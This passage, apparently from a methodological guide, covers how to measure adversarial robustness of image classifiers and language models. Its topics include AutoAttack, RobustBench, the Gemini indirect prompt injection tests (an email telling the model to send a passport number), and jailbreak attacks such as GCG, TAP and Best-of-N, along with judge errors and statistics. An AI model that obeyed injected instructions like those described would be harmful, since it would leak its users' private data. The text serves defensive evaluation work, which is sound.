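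Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, divides one gap between logits by another:

$$\text{DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5, both before and after the multiplication. One published CIFAR-10 network with very large logits classified 79.7% of images correctly under APGD with the usual loss, but 41.2% with this loss.

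AutoAttack counts an image as safe only if all four attacks fail on it. An attacker needs only one of them to work, and different attacks may break different images. If attack A breaks 500 of 1,000 images and attack B breaks 500 others, each leaves a score of 50%, although no image is safe. In symbols, where *a* is an attack and *a*(*x*) the image it produces from *x*,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a\mathbf{1}[\text{right on }a(x_i)]\;\le\;\min_a\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{right on }a(x_i)]$$

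The left-hand side takes the worst result for each image, and the right-hand side takes the single attack that lowers overall accuracy the most. On a k-Winners-Take-All network, the four attacks individually left accuracies of 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4%, while taking the worst result for each image left 18.5%.

Using several attacks can reverse a comparison. Feature scattering is a variant of adversarial training that Croce and Hein tested alongside the standard version:

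| | APGD with the usual loss | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.0% |
| Feature scattering | 64.4% | 36.6% |

Switching to feature scattering appears to improve robustness by almost 20 points when only the first attack is used, but it lowers robustness by about 7 points when all four are used.

On 48 of 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and on 13 of them the gap was more than 10 points. On the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a test with 180 restarts of PGD. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It can't replace an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each defence needs its own approach.

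### RobustBench and its doubtful entries

RobustBench lists two robust accuracies for each network on its leaderboard. One comes from AutoAttack. The other, which determines the ranking, is the lowest accuracy that any attack known to the maintainers has produced. A separate column flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a budget of 8/255 listed 98 defended networks, none from after 2024. The top network had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network ranked 79th, with 44.04% robust accuracy.

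Three entries are before-and-after comparisons because each adds a component to another network on the list. MeanSparse is an operation that developers add to a finished network, and the neural ODE block is a layer designed to be stable under small disturbances.

| Original network and change | AutoAttack, before and after | Best known, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, with MeanSparse | 73.71% → 75.28% | 73.71% → 73.10% |
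| RaWideResNet-70-16, with MeanSparse | 71.07% → 72.08% | 71.07% → 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, with a neural ODE block | 66.58% → 71.28% | 66.56% → 64.20% |

All three changes look like improvements under AutoAttack but lower accuracy under the best known attacks. For MeanSparse, the lower figures came from APGD with backward pass differentiable approximation, the technique that also gets around the staircase. For the neural ODE block, they came from attacks made on the original network. The 75.3% robust accuracy of the strongest CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's collection matches the AutoAttack score in the first row, so it is probably about two points too high.

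RobustBench flags the neural ODE entry but neither MeanSparse entry, so the absence of a flag doesn't mean AutoAttack's score is right. The other flagged entry is the k-Winners-Take-All network, whose score fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when testers restarted Square Attack 30 times. About a third of the entries are marked "unknown" in that column.

The best known accuracy also depends on who has tried to break a network. A network may keep a high rank only because nobody has attacked it since its release.

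### Checks that expose a weak attack

Some results are impossible, or at least very unlikely, if an attack is working properly. A tester can look for them without knowing the true robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues list several such signs, which lead to the following checks:

1. **Success should rise with the budget.** A larger budget allows every alteration that a smaller one does. If success stays flat, the attack is probably stuck.
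2. **An unlimited budget should break the model completely.** The attacker can then replace any picture with one from another class. One paper that Tramèr and colleagues retested had allowed changes of half the pixel range on MNIST, enough to turn every digit grey, yet its attacks never brought accuracy down to zero.
3. **More iterations should raise success until it levels off.** If success is still rising when the attack stops, the score is too high. The original k-Winners-Take-All tests used only 20 to 40 steps.
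4. **Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks.** An iterative attack that does worse has probably got stuck at a local peak of the loss.
5. **White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks.** A black-box attacker doesn't know the network's parameters. Anyone who does know them can still use every black-box method, so should do at least as well.
6. **Random guessing shouldn't find what a gradient attack misses.** If 100,000 random alterations turn up adversarial examples for an image that PGD couldn't break, PGD is failing.

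The fifth check would have exposed two of the cases above. The adversarially trained Inception-v3 scored 73.4% against the white-box one-step attack but only 59.2% against attacks made on other networks. With ordinary training, the white-box score was the lower of the two, as is normal, at 30.4% versus 48.8%. The thermometer-encoding paper itself reported 80% against its white-box attack and 67% against attacks made on another network.

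A tester should run these checks on both models. If only the modified model fails one, the measured gain may come from a broken attack. If both models fail, neither score is good evidence of robustness.

Passing the checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the original evaluation of *The Odds are Odd*, but their adaptive attack defeated the defense completely. The black-box check also depends on having a good black-box attack. Adversarial images made on another network often fail to transfer, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Attacks that query the model directly, such as Square Attack, are a better check.

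### Equal compute and equal effort

Equal compute means giving the attack the same number of gradient calculations or queries on each model. Equal effort means trying equally hard to break each model, which includes studying how it works and choosing a suitable loss.

The k-Winners-Take-All retest shows how much these standards can differ. A 40-step PGD attack calculates 40 gradients per image. The attack that finally worked calculated 20,000 at each of 100 steps, or two million per image. A test with equal compute would have stopped long before that, and the network would have appeared robust.

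Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. They argue that a model that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is right when the threat model concerns only whether an adversarial example exists within the budget. The tester should then keep running the attack on each model until more steps stop helping, even if one model takes a thousand times longer.

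If the developer's aim is to make attacks take too much effort to be practical, as the KataGo researchers hoped, the tester should measure that effort. Curves like those of Dong and colleagues can show how much more effort an attacker needs for the same success rate. The developer should then claim that attacks take more effort, without suggesting that fewer adversarial examples exist. A more efficient attack could remove that advantage.

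Equal effort is harder to measure because it includes human work. Developers may put less effort into breaking a defence they have just built, and Carlini and colleagues urge them to try as hard as they can to defeat it. The opposite bias is also possible, since a researcher might spend three weeks attacking the modified model and only run a standard attack on the original. This hardly matters if the standard attack already breaks the original on every input, but it can matter a lot if the original is adversarially trained. In the first MeanSparse comparison, for example, the best known accuracy fell by only 0.61 points. The original network has the same score under AutoAttack as under any known attack, perhaps because nobody has tried as hard to break it.

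A partial remedy is to run every attack developed for either model on both, where possible, and take each model's worst result on each input. The tester should also report the time spent attacking each model.

### Fine-tuning Gemini against indirect prompt injection

The same problem affects language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models against instructions hidden in material that a model reads for a user. For example, an email might contain text telling the model to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The attack succeeds only if the model makes the function call that sends the correct information.

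For Gemini 2.5, the developers added adversarial fine-tuning. They trained the model on conversations that contained hidden instructions, with responses that ignored those instructions and did what the user had asked.

The testers first used 1,799 stored prompts containing hidden instructions they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The testers then ran three automated attacks from scratch against each model. The table shows the share of test conversations in which each attack's best set of instructions obtained the passport number.

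| Scenario and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell by about 47 points. But an attacker can choose the best attack, and the success rate of that attack fell by 46 points for email and only 5 for the calendar. The fine-tuning data included the email function but not the calendar one, which may partly explain the difference.

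Shi and colleagues concluded that without the new attacks they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. The stored prompts covered five other tools and more kinds of private data, so the gap between 18% and 94.6% isn't an exact measure of the overestimate. The researchers call the new attacks adaptive because the search ran against the defended model. But the three methods had also helped produce the training data, and an attack designed specifically around the fine-tuning might have done better.

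The attacks also didn't clearly need more queries against Gemini 2.5. TAP found its best calendar instructions after 2,160 queries to Gemini 2.5, compared with 4,320 for Gemini 2.0. For email, Actor-Critic needed 1,560 queries for Gemini 2.5 and 540 for Gemini 2.0. These counts don't correspond to the same success rate, since the best instructions for Gemini 2.5 worked less often.

The testers also tried eight external defences on Gemini 2.0, such as filters and added instructions, against each of the three attacks. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks optimised with the defence in place did at least as well as attacks optimised without it, but in the other eight they did worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the search poor feedback without making the model safe, much as masked gradients do for image classifiers. Testers therefore need to run both kinds of attack and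 count the stronger result. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published language-model defences it retested, many of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

One external defence, which added a warning after the retrieved material not to reveal private information, held up fairly well. In the calendar scenario, the warning cut TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.0 from 100% to 10.8%. With the same warning, the rate on Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%, so most of the protection in this scenario came from the warning. But the warning could stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues think it may work less well against attacks that involve several function calls.

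## Grading language-model responses before and after

In Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini, an attack succeeded only if the model made a function call that sent the right passport number, a condition that a program can check. Most jailbreak tests have no such criterion. A picture of a panda has one correct label, but a request for a napalm recipe can get many different safe or dangerous replies. Because replies are partly random, the same prompt may also get a refusal on one attempt and a recipe on the next. The measured attack success rate therefore depends on the model, the number of attempts, and how the judge grades the replies.

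### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare jailbreak tests to clinical trials. Suppose 65% of patients survive for two years on a new drug and 40% survive for three years on the old one. The new drug may be no better, because on any drug fewer patients survive three years than two. Enrolling more patients wouldn't fix the comparison, since the two percentages measure different things.

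An attack success rate likewise estimates the probability that a certain kind of attack achieves a certain kind of goal. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for drawing conclusions from comparing such rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the probabilities be worth comparing, for example because both describe an attacker who gets ten tries. Measurement validity requires that the reported rates estimate those probabilities accurately.

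To define the probability of success, a tester needs a threat model that also specifies which replies count as a success and which forbidden requests the test represents. The test uses a judge to approximate the definition of success and a list of prompts to approximate the full range of requests. A comparison becomes less coherent if the definition changes between the two tests, and it becomes less valid if the judge or the prompts match the definition poorly.

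### Success within several attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Suppose a change cuts the success rate per attempt from 5% to 1%.

| Attempts allowed | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63.4% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 99.3% |

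A change to a model might raise the average number of attempts an attacker needs from 20 to 100. That is useful protection if the service suspends an account after ten suspicious requests, but almost none against someone who can automate 500 attempts. The developer should therefore base the number of attempts tested on the threat model, and use the same number before and after the change.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that Huang and colleagues broke this rule in a 2023 study comparing two attacks on Llama 2, a chat model from Meta. Generation Exploitation, which samples many replies to the same request under different settings, had a success rate of 89%. GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request, had a rate of 31%. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies per request (eight under each of 49 settings), and a scoring model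 chose the most promising one for the judge. GCG used one reply per request. A request that works on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392, so the 58-point gap is poor evidence that Generation Exploitation is the better attack.

Two models can have the same one-attempt success rate but very different rates after repeated attempts, because some requests succeed more easily than others. Suppose that 20 of 100 forbidden requests always work on the original model and the other 80 never do, while every request works 20% of the time on the modified model. Both models have a one-attempt success rate of 20%. After 50 attempts at each request, the share of requests that have worked at least once is still 20% for the original model but nearly 100% for the modified one.

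Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they sampled 49 Llama 2 replies to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The settings varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. In the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but fewer requests had almost no chance of succeeding.

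In a second experiment, they sent 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues to the smaller Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. Without a jailbreak, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on this model, although a different judge graded it. Even if a single attempt rarely succeeds after a change, an attacker may therefore still succeed by repeating the request.

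A tester can measure how much success rates vary between attacks by running each attack many times. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, ran each of 384 attacks 50 times against a system built on GPT-4o and calculated a success rate for each. Many of the rates were near zero, but some attacks succeeded much more often. Doing this before and after a change would show whether the change blocked the reliable attacks or only those that rarely worked. Fifty runs can't reliably distinguish an attack that never works from one that works 1% of the time, because the second has a 61% chance of failing all 50.

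### What counts as a success

Two recent studies used very different rules for grading replies by hand. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human raters scored each reply from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or higher as harmful. A score of 3 covers replies that give some relevant information but with significant caveats or incomplete instructions. Factual mistakes didn't affect the score, because the raters were assessing whether the model was willing to comply.

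In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the reply gave specific, usable guidance towards the attacker's goal. The reply's opening words made no difference, so an attack succeeded if the model apologised and then gave the instructions, and failed if the model began with "Sure, here's how" but never gave them.

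Suppose a chat model used to answer forbidden requests in full, and after a change it answers them vaguely and with warnings. Under the rules in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack success rate may not change, because a vague answer can still score 3, which counts as a success. Under FAR.AI's rules, the rate may fall to zero. The first rules suit a developer who wants to know whether the model has become less willing to help, and the second suit one who wants to know whether attackers get anything they can use. The developer has to choose before seeing the results, because either set of rules could make the change look better.

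The list of forbidden requests can also include harmless ones. Chu and colleagues' 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the list's ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's usage policy. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. If a change makes a model refuse harmless requests on such a list, the attack success rate falls and the developer reports over-refusal as robustness.

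### How judge errors distort a comparison

Reading every reply by hand takes too long for a large test, so testers usually use another language model as the judge. It can make two kinds of mistake, and two rates describe how often it avoids one and makes the other. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake. If *a* is the true attack success rate, the expected measured rate is

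$$\text{measured rate}=\text{TPR}\times a+\text{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Suppose that attacks truly succeed 40% of the time both before and after a change, and that the judge's FPR is 5% throughout. The modified model writes in a drier style, without the eager phrases that the judge associates with compliance, so the TPR falls from 90% to 60%:

- Before the change, the measured rate is 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 39%.
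- After the change, it is 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 27%.

The developer would report a 12-point improvement in a model that is as easy to break as before. Using the same judge both times doesn't prevent this, because the judge's error rates depend on the replies it reads.

A judge that is equally accurate on both models can still make one look easier to break when they are equally robust. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time, with a judge that grades 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

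Repeated attempts make false positives much worse. If a model never complies, but the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each refusal, the chance of at least one flag in 100 attempts is 99.4%. That model would get the same score as one that actually complies on 5% of attempts. Some of the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues measured on Llama 2 may have come from such mistakes, since they assumed a perfect judge for that part of their argument.

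*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this problem in Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for replies that the judge had wrongly flagged.

Changing the judge can also reverse a result. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a jailbreak that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested on two of Anthropic's models. With a rule-based judge, the success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, it was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. Switching from Haiku to Sonnet would appear to raise the success rate by 16 percentage points under the first judge and lower it by 28 under the second.

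### Judge errors measured on different models and replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides human labels for 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from four models. Raters agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. On replies to unaltered forbidden requests, one of these judges classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies correctly and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

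These accuracies don't apply to jailbreak tests in general, because the raters saw only replies that one judge had already flagged. That left out most plain refusals, which are easy to grade. But the results do show how badly judges can do on difficult replies, and that their accuracy can vary with the model that wrote the replies. The study didn't include models with added defences, whose replies may be even harder to grade.

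Timm and colleagues checked FAR.AI's automatic grading against human labels for 600 attacks on four models, two of which had much stronger safeguards than the other two.

| Model attacked | Failed attacks wrongly flagged | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | No successes found |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | No successes found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
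| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |

Timm and colleagues concluded that grading errors don't affect their comparisons between models. The similar error rates for Gemini and Grok support this for those two. The human labellers confirmed no successes for the better-protected models, so nobody can calculate what share of successes the automatic grading missed there. Finding no successes in 100 replies is good evidence that the success rate is low, but an attack with a 1% success rate would also produce none more than a third of the time.

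Human labels contain mistakes too. The labellers first marked five GPT-5.5 replies as successes, but the automatic grading had counted none of them as successes. Reviewers then reread the replies without seeing the earlier verdicts and reclassified all five as failures. They checked only replies where the human and automatic grades disagreed, so any mistakes the two shared remain in the table.

A judge's mistakes may also all go in one direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested a defence that detects harmful prompts and adjusts the model's internal signals to make a refusal more likely. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, one jailbreak's success rate, as scored by an automatic judge, fell from 98% to 5%. Two human raters agreed with the judge 94.8% of the time, and its mistakes all overstated the attacks' success. Such mistakes don't hide successful attacks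 on the defended model, but they could inflate the original model's 98%.

Hedged replies are a common source of false positives. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that accept spoken requests, compared a judge's verdicts with human labels on 500 replies. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe replies but wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then gave related but harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger or advice on prevention.

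*SARSteer* concludes that the judge overstates the risk, so the defence probably works better than its scores suggest. This follows only if the judge wrongly flags safe replies at a similar rate before and after the change. Suppose a model refuses every forbidden request, but the judge wrongly flags 14% of the refusals because they include long explanations. If a change makes the refusals short and the false flags disappear, the measured rate falls from 14% to zero without any real improvement. A change that makes the explanations longer could instead hide a real improvement by adding false flags. Finding out whether the judge's errors make the defence look better or worse would require splitting *SARSteer*'s 500 labels by whether each reply came from before or after the defence was applied.

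Judges also have trouble with replies that change direction or make no sense. *GuidedBench* (2025) lists incoherent replies among those that judges wrongly count as successes, along with replies that agree to help and then refuse before saying anything useful. The tester has to decide how to count incoherent replies, and the choice can create or remove an apparent improvement. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) excludes them from its rates. Suppose the original model gives 30 harmful answers and 70 refusals, and the modified model gives 15 harmful answers, 35 refusals and 50 incoherent replies. The success rate stays at 30% if the incoherent replies are excluded, but falls to 15% if they count as failed attacks. An attacker can't use incoherent replies, so the lower figure is usually the relevant one, but the developer should report the 50 incoherent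 replies beside it. Some defences, such as circuit breakers, deliberately train a model to write meaningless text when it would otherwise produce something harmful.

Using several judges is a partial safeguard against false gains. *ShallowDefend* (2026) warns that an improvement under one judge may disappear under another, and reports results from several. It found only moderate agreement between judges, as did *PandaGuard* (2025), which compared a rule-based judge with three language models. Comparing judges can expose a gain that depends on the choice of judge, but one that appears under all of them could still be false, because judges can share weaknesses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously about the replies to several requests and were consistently wrong.

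### What to fix and what to log

A tester should keep the following the same for both models, apart from whatever the developer is deliberately changing, and record them in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test:

- the forbidden requests, and the exact prompts or attack program used to make them into jailbreaks
- the system prompt, meaning the developer's instructions that the model receives before the user's message
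- the temperature and any other settings that control how the model chooses words
- the maximum length of a reply
- the number of attempts at each request, and how many must succeed for the request to count
- the judge's version, instructions and threshold, and how the tester counts incoherent replies
- the software, hardware and number format used to run the model

Reply length matters because a model may begin to comply and then refuse. If the reply is cut off at 50 words, the judge may receive only the compliant opening and count the attack as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which measured success rates fell as replies got longer, and suggest that the judge's errors may vary with length. Timm and colleagues allowed Grok 4.3 replies of up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) and Grok 4.5 replies of up to 30,000. They estimate that the lower limit may have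 cut off fewer than 0.1% of replies, so it probably made little difference.

Fixing the settings doesn't always make replies repeatable. Chouldechova and colleagues set Llama 2 to choose the most likely word every time, which should give the same reply, but they sometimes got slightly different ones. They suspected that the differences came from the number format and from how the software split the model across several processors. Testers therefore need to repeat their attempts even at settings that should remove all randomness.

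Testers should save every reply and its grade, not just the final rates. They can then calculate the success rate within any smaller number of attempts, or regrade all the old replies if the judge changes. Saving the replies is especially important when another company runs the judge, since that company may update or withdraw it without notice.

### Correcting the rates with human labels

People can grade a sample of replies and use it to estimate how far the judge's figures are off. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology, where researchers estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It solves the earlier equation for the true success rate:

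$$\hat a=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how to estimate the two error rates by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels. In the example where the measured rate fell from 39% to 27%, suppose that people grade 200 random replies from each model, without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided:

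| | Real successes flagged by the judge | Failed attacks flagged by the judge | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 120 (5%) | (39 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 40% |
| Modified model | 48 of 80 (60%) | 6 of 120 (5%) | (27 − 5) / (60 − 5) = 40% |

The correction removes the false improvement when it uses the grader's error rates for each model. To save work, a developer might label replies from the original model only and use the grader's error rates on those replies for both models. The modified model's corrected rate would then be (27 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 26%, and the false improvement would grow from 12 points without correction to 14.

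Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses exam questions rather than attacks to show that this can happen with real models, and that using the same error rates for both models can even make the better one look worse. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the difference between TPR and FPR was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B (random guessing would give zero). The correction divides by this difference, so at 0.09 it magnifies any error in the measured rate about elevenfold. Fiedler recommends checking the difference for each model and treating all the estimates with caution when it is low. The confidence intervals for the corrected rates also have to include the uncertainty from the labelled samples.

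*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the measured rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirm as harmful. This deals with false positives but ignores the successes that the judge missed. In the example, it would give 36% before the change and 24% after it, leaving the false 12-point improvement in place. To catch this kind of error, a tester has to label some of the replies that the judge didn't flag.

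When a change seems to have worked very well, the judge may flag almost nothing from the modified model. A random sample of replies may then contain no real successes, as with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the tester can't estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR). The tester can have people read all the flagged replies and a large random sample of the others. If they find no successes in 300 unflagged replies, the success rate among all unflagged replies is unlikely to be more than about 1%. Even 1% could be too high if an attacker can make 100 attempts.

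## Whether the difference is larger than chance

In the invented example, the modified model withstood the attack on 480 of 1,000 photographs and the original model on 450. Even if the attack was equally strong against both, the gain of 30 could be luck, because a different 1,000 photographs would have given somewhat different scores. The likelihood of that depends on how many photographs the attack succeeded on against only one of the two models, which the totals don't show.

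### A paired test on the 1,000 items

The tester attacked both models on the same photographs, so every item has two results:

| | Modified model right under attack | Modified model wrong under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model right under attack | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Original model wrong under attack | 80 | 470 | 550 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

The models had the same result on 870 items, which therefore don't favour either model. Of the other 130, 80 favour the modified model and 50 favour the original. If the change made no difference overall, each of these 130 items would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the split is from even. With *b* items that only the original model withstood and *c* that only the modified model withstood, the statistic is

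$$\frac{(c-b)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(80-50)^2}{130}=\frac{900}{130}=6.9$$

If the change made no difference, about 0.9% of such tests would give a value at least this large, written as p ≈ 0.009. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which requires a statistic above 3.84. When the models disagree on only a few items, the tester should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. For a split of 9 to 3, McNemar's formula gives p ≈ 0.08, but the exact value is about 0.15.

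A confidence interval shows how large the gain might be. With *n* items and a measured gain of Δ, the 95% interval is

$$\Delta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n-\Delta^2}{n}} = 3.0 \pm 2.2\ \text{points}$$

The data are therefore compatible with a true gain of 0.8 to 5.2 points. The developer has good evidence of an improvement, but the improvement may be less than one point.

An unpaired test treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of 1,000 photographs. On the same totals, it gives an interval of 3.0 ± 4.4 points and p ≈ 0.18, so the gain no longer looks significant. The unpaired test allows for the possibility that one model got easier photographs by chance, which can't happen when both get the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis for this reason. Pairing requires no extra data and reduces the uncertainty whenever the two models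 tend to fail on the same items.

Pairing helps less when the two models fail on different items. Suppose the totals are still 450 and 480, but 200 items are safe only with the original model and 230 only with the modified one. The statistic falls to 900/430, or 2.1, with p ≈ 0.15 and an interval of 3.0 ± 4.1 points. A reader who sees only the two robust accuracies can't tell this case from the previous one, so the developer should also publish *b* and *c*, or the result for every item.

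Sometimes the totals alone can show that a gain is doubtful. In the ReBAT comparison, training with a stronger attack raised the number of images classified correctly under AutoAttack by 19 out of 10,000. That gain is significant only if the two networks' results differ on fewer than 94 images, or less than 1% of the test set. Networks with similar robust accuracy can differ on many more than that.

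### Negative flips

The modified model in the example is more robust on average, but the attack now succeeds on 50 of the 450 items where it failed against the original model. These are called negative flips, and they matter most when someone relies on particular items staying safe. For example, a virus scanner must keep catching the malware it already catches.

In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) counted negative flips under attack for seven published CIFAR-10 networks. They ran a new attack against each network on 2,000 test images, using 50 steps of APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255. They then treated each possible pair of networks as an update from one to the other. Even when the new network was more robust, roughly 2% to 6% of all images were safe before the update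 and broken after it.

Three of the updates show how much such gains can differ in how reliable they are. The last two columns are calculated from the error and flip rates that Angioni and colleagues report.

| Update | Robust accuracy | Newly broken images | Newly safe images | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 3 to network 5 | 58.45% → 59.35% | 126 | 144 | 1.2 (p ≈ 0.27) |
| Network 5 to network 7 | 59.35% → 63.30% | 99 | 178 | 22.5 (p < 0.001) |
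| Network 1 to network 7 | 55.85% → 63.30% | 65 | 214 | 79.6 (p < 0.001) |

The gain of 0.9 points in the first row could easily be due to chance, yet the update made 126 previously safe images vulnerable. If the ReBAT networks had negative flips on even 2% of their 10,000 images, the statistic for their gain of 19 images would be only 0.9.

Angioni and colleagues also tried to prevent negative flips. Their method, robustness-congruent adversarial training, starts from the new network and trains it further on attacked images, with the loss

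$$\gamma\,L(y,f(x'))+\alpha\,D\big(f(x'),f_{\text{new}}(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathbf{1}[\text{old network right on }x']\;D\big(f(x'),f_{\text{old}}(x')\big)$$

Here *x′* is the attacked image, and *D* measures how far apart two networks' logits are. The first term rewards correct answers and the second keeps the network close to the new one it started from. The third pulls it towards the old network, but only on attacked images that the old network classifies correctly. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1.

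The benefit under attack was small. Across ten updates, replacing the old network without the extra training produced negative flips on an average of 4.93% of images. The extra training reduced this by 0.18 points, or fewer than four images in 2,000. In three of the ten updates, the number of flips rose. The average robust error also rose by 0.29 points. On clean images, the method reduced flips by a full point. An earlier method that doesn't account for attacks reduced clean flips even more, but raised flips under attack by 11 points. Angioni and colleagues present their method as a partial remedy. They don't report error bars, so it isn't clear that the 0.18-point reduction under attack is real.

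*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) also reports negative flips, with updates making detectors miss up to 3–6% of the malware they had previously caught. Penalizing these flips during training reduced them by up to half. The change in accuracy equals the share of positive flips, where the new model fixes an old mistake, minus the share of negative flips. Accuracy therefore stays the same whether an update fixes 10% of items and breaks 10%, or fixes 30% and breaks 30%.

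Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to open language models on ordinary questions, without attacks. On one set of programming tasks, the old models solved 121 to 296 tasks, and each updated model failed 17 to 40 of those its predecessor had solved. They express the flip rate as a share of the items the old model got right, whereas Angioni and colleagues use all items. The 50 flips in the 1,000-item example would be 11% by the first definition and 5% by the second. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in language-model updates that brought smaller gains.

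Some apparent flips are due to chance. Suppose every forbidden request has a 20% chance of success on both the original and the modified chat model, and the tester tries each request once on each model. About 16% of the requests will fail on the original model and succeed on the modified one, even though the modification had no effect on the success rate, and another 16% will do the opposite. Testing the original model twice shows how many flips to expect from chance alone. Sheng and Lu cite a method by Cacioli (2026) that samples each item repeatedly before deciding whether the model's behaviour on it has changed.

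### Test items, attack runs and training runs

The interval of 3.0 ± 2.2 points accounts only for the random choice of test photographs, not for randomness in the attack or the training.

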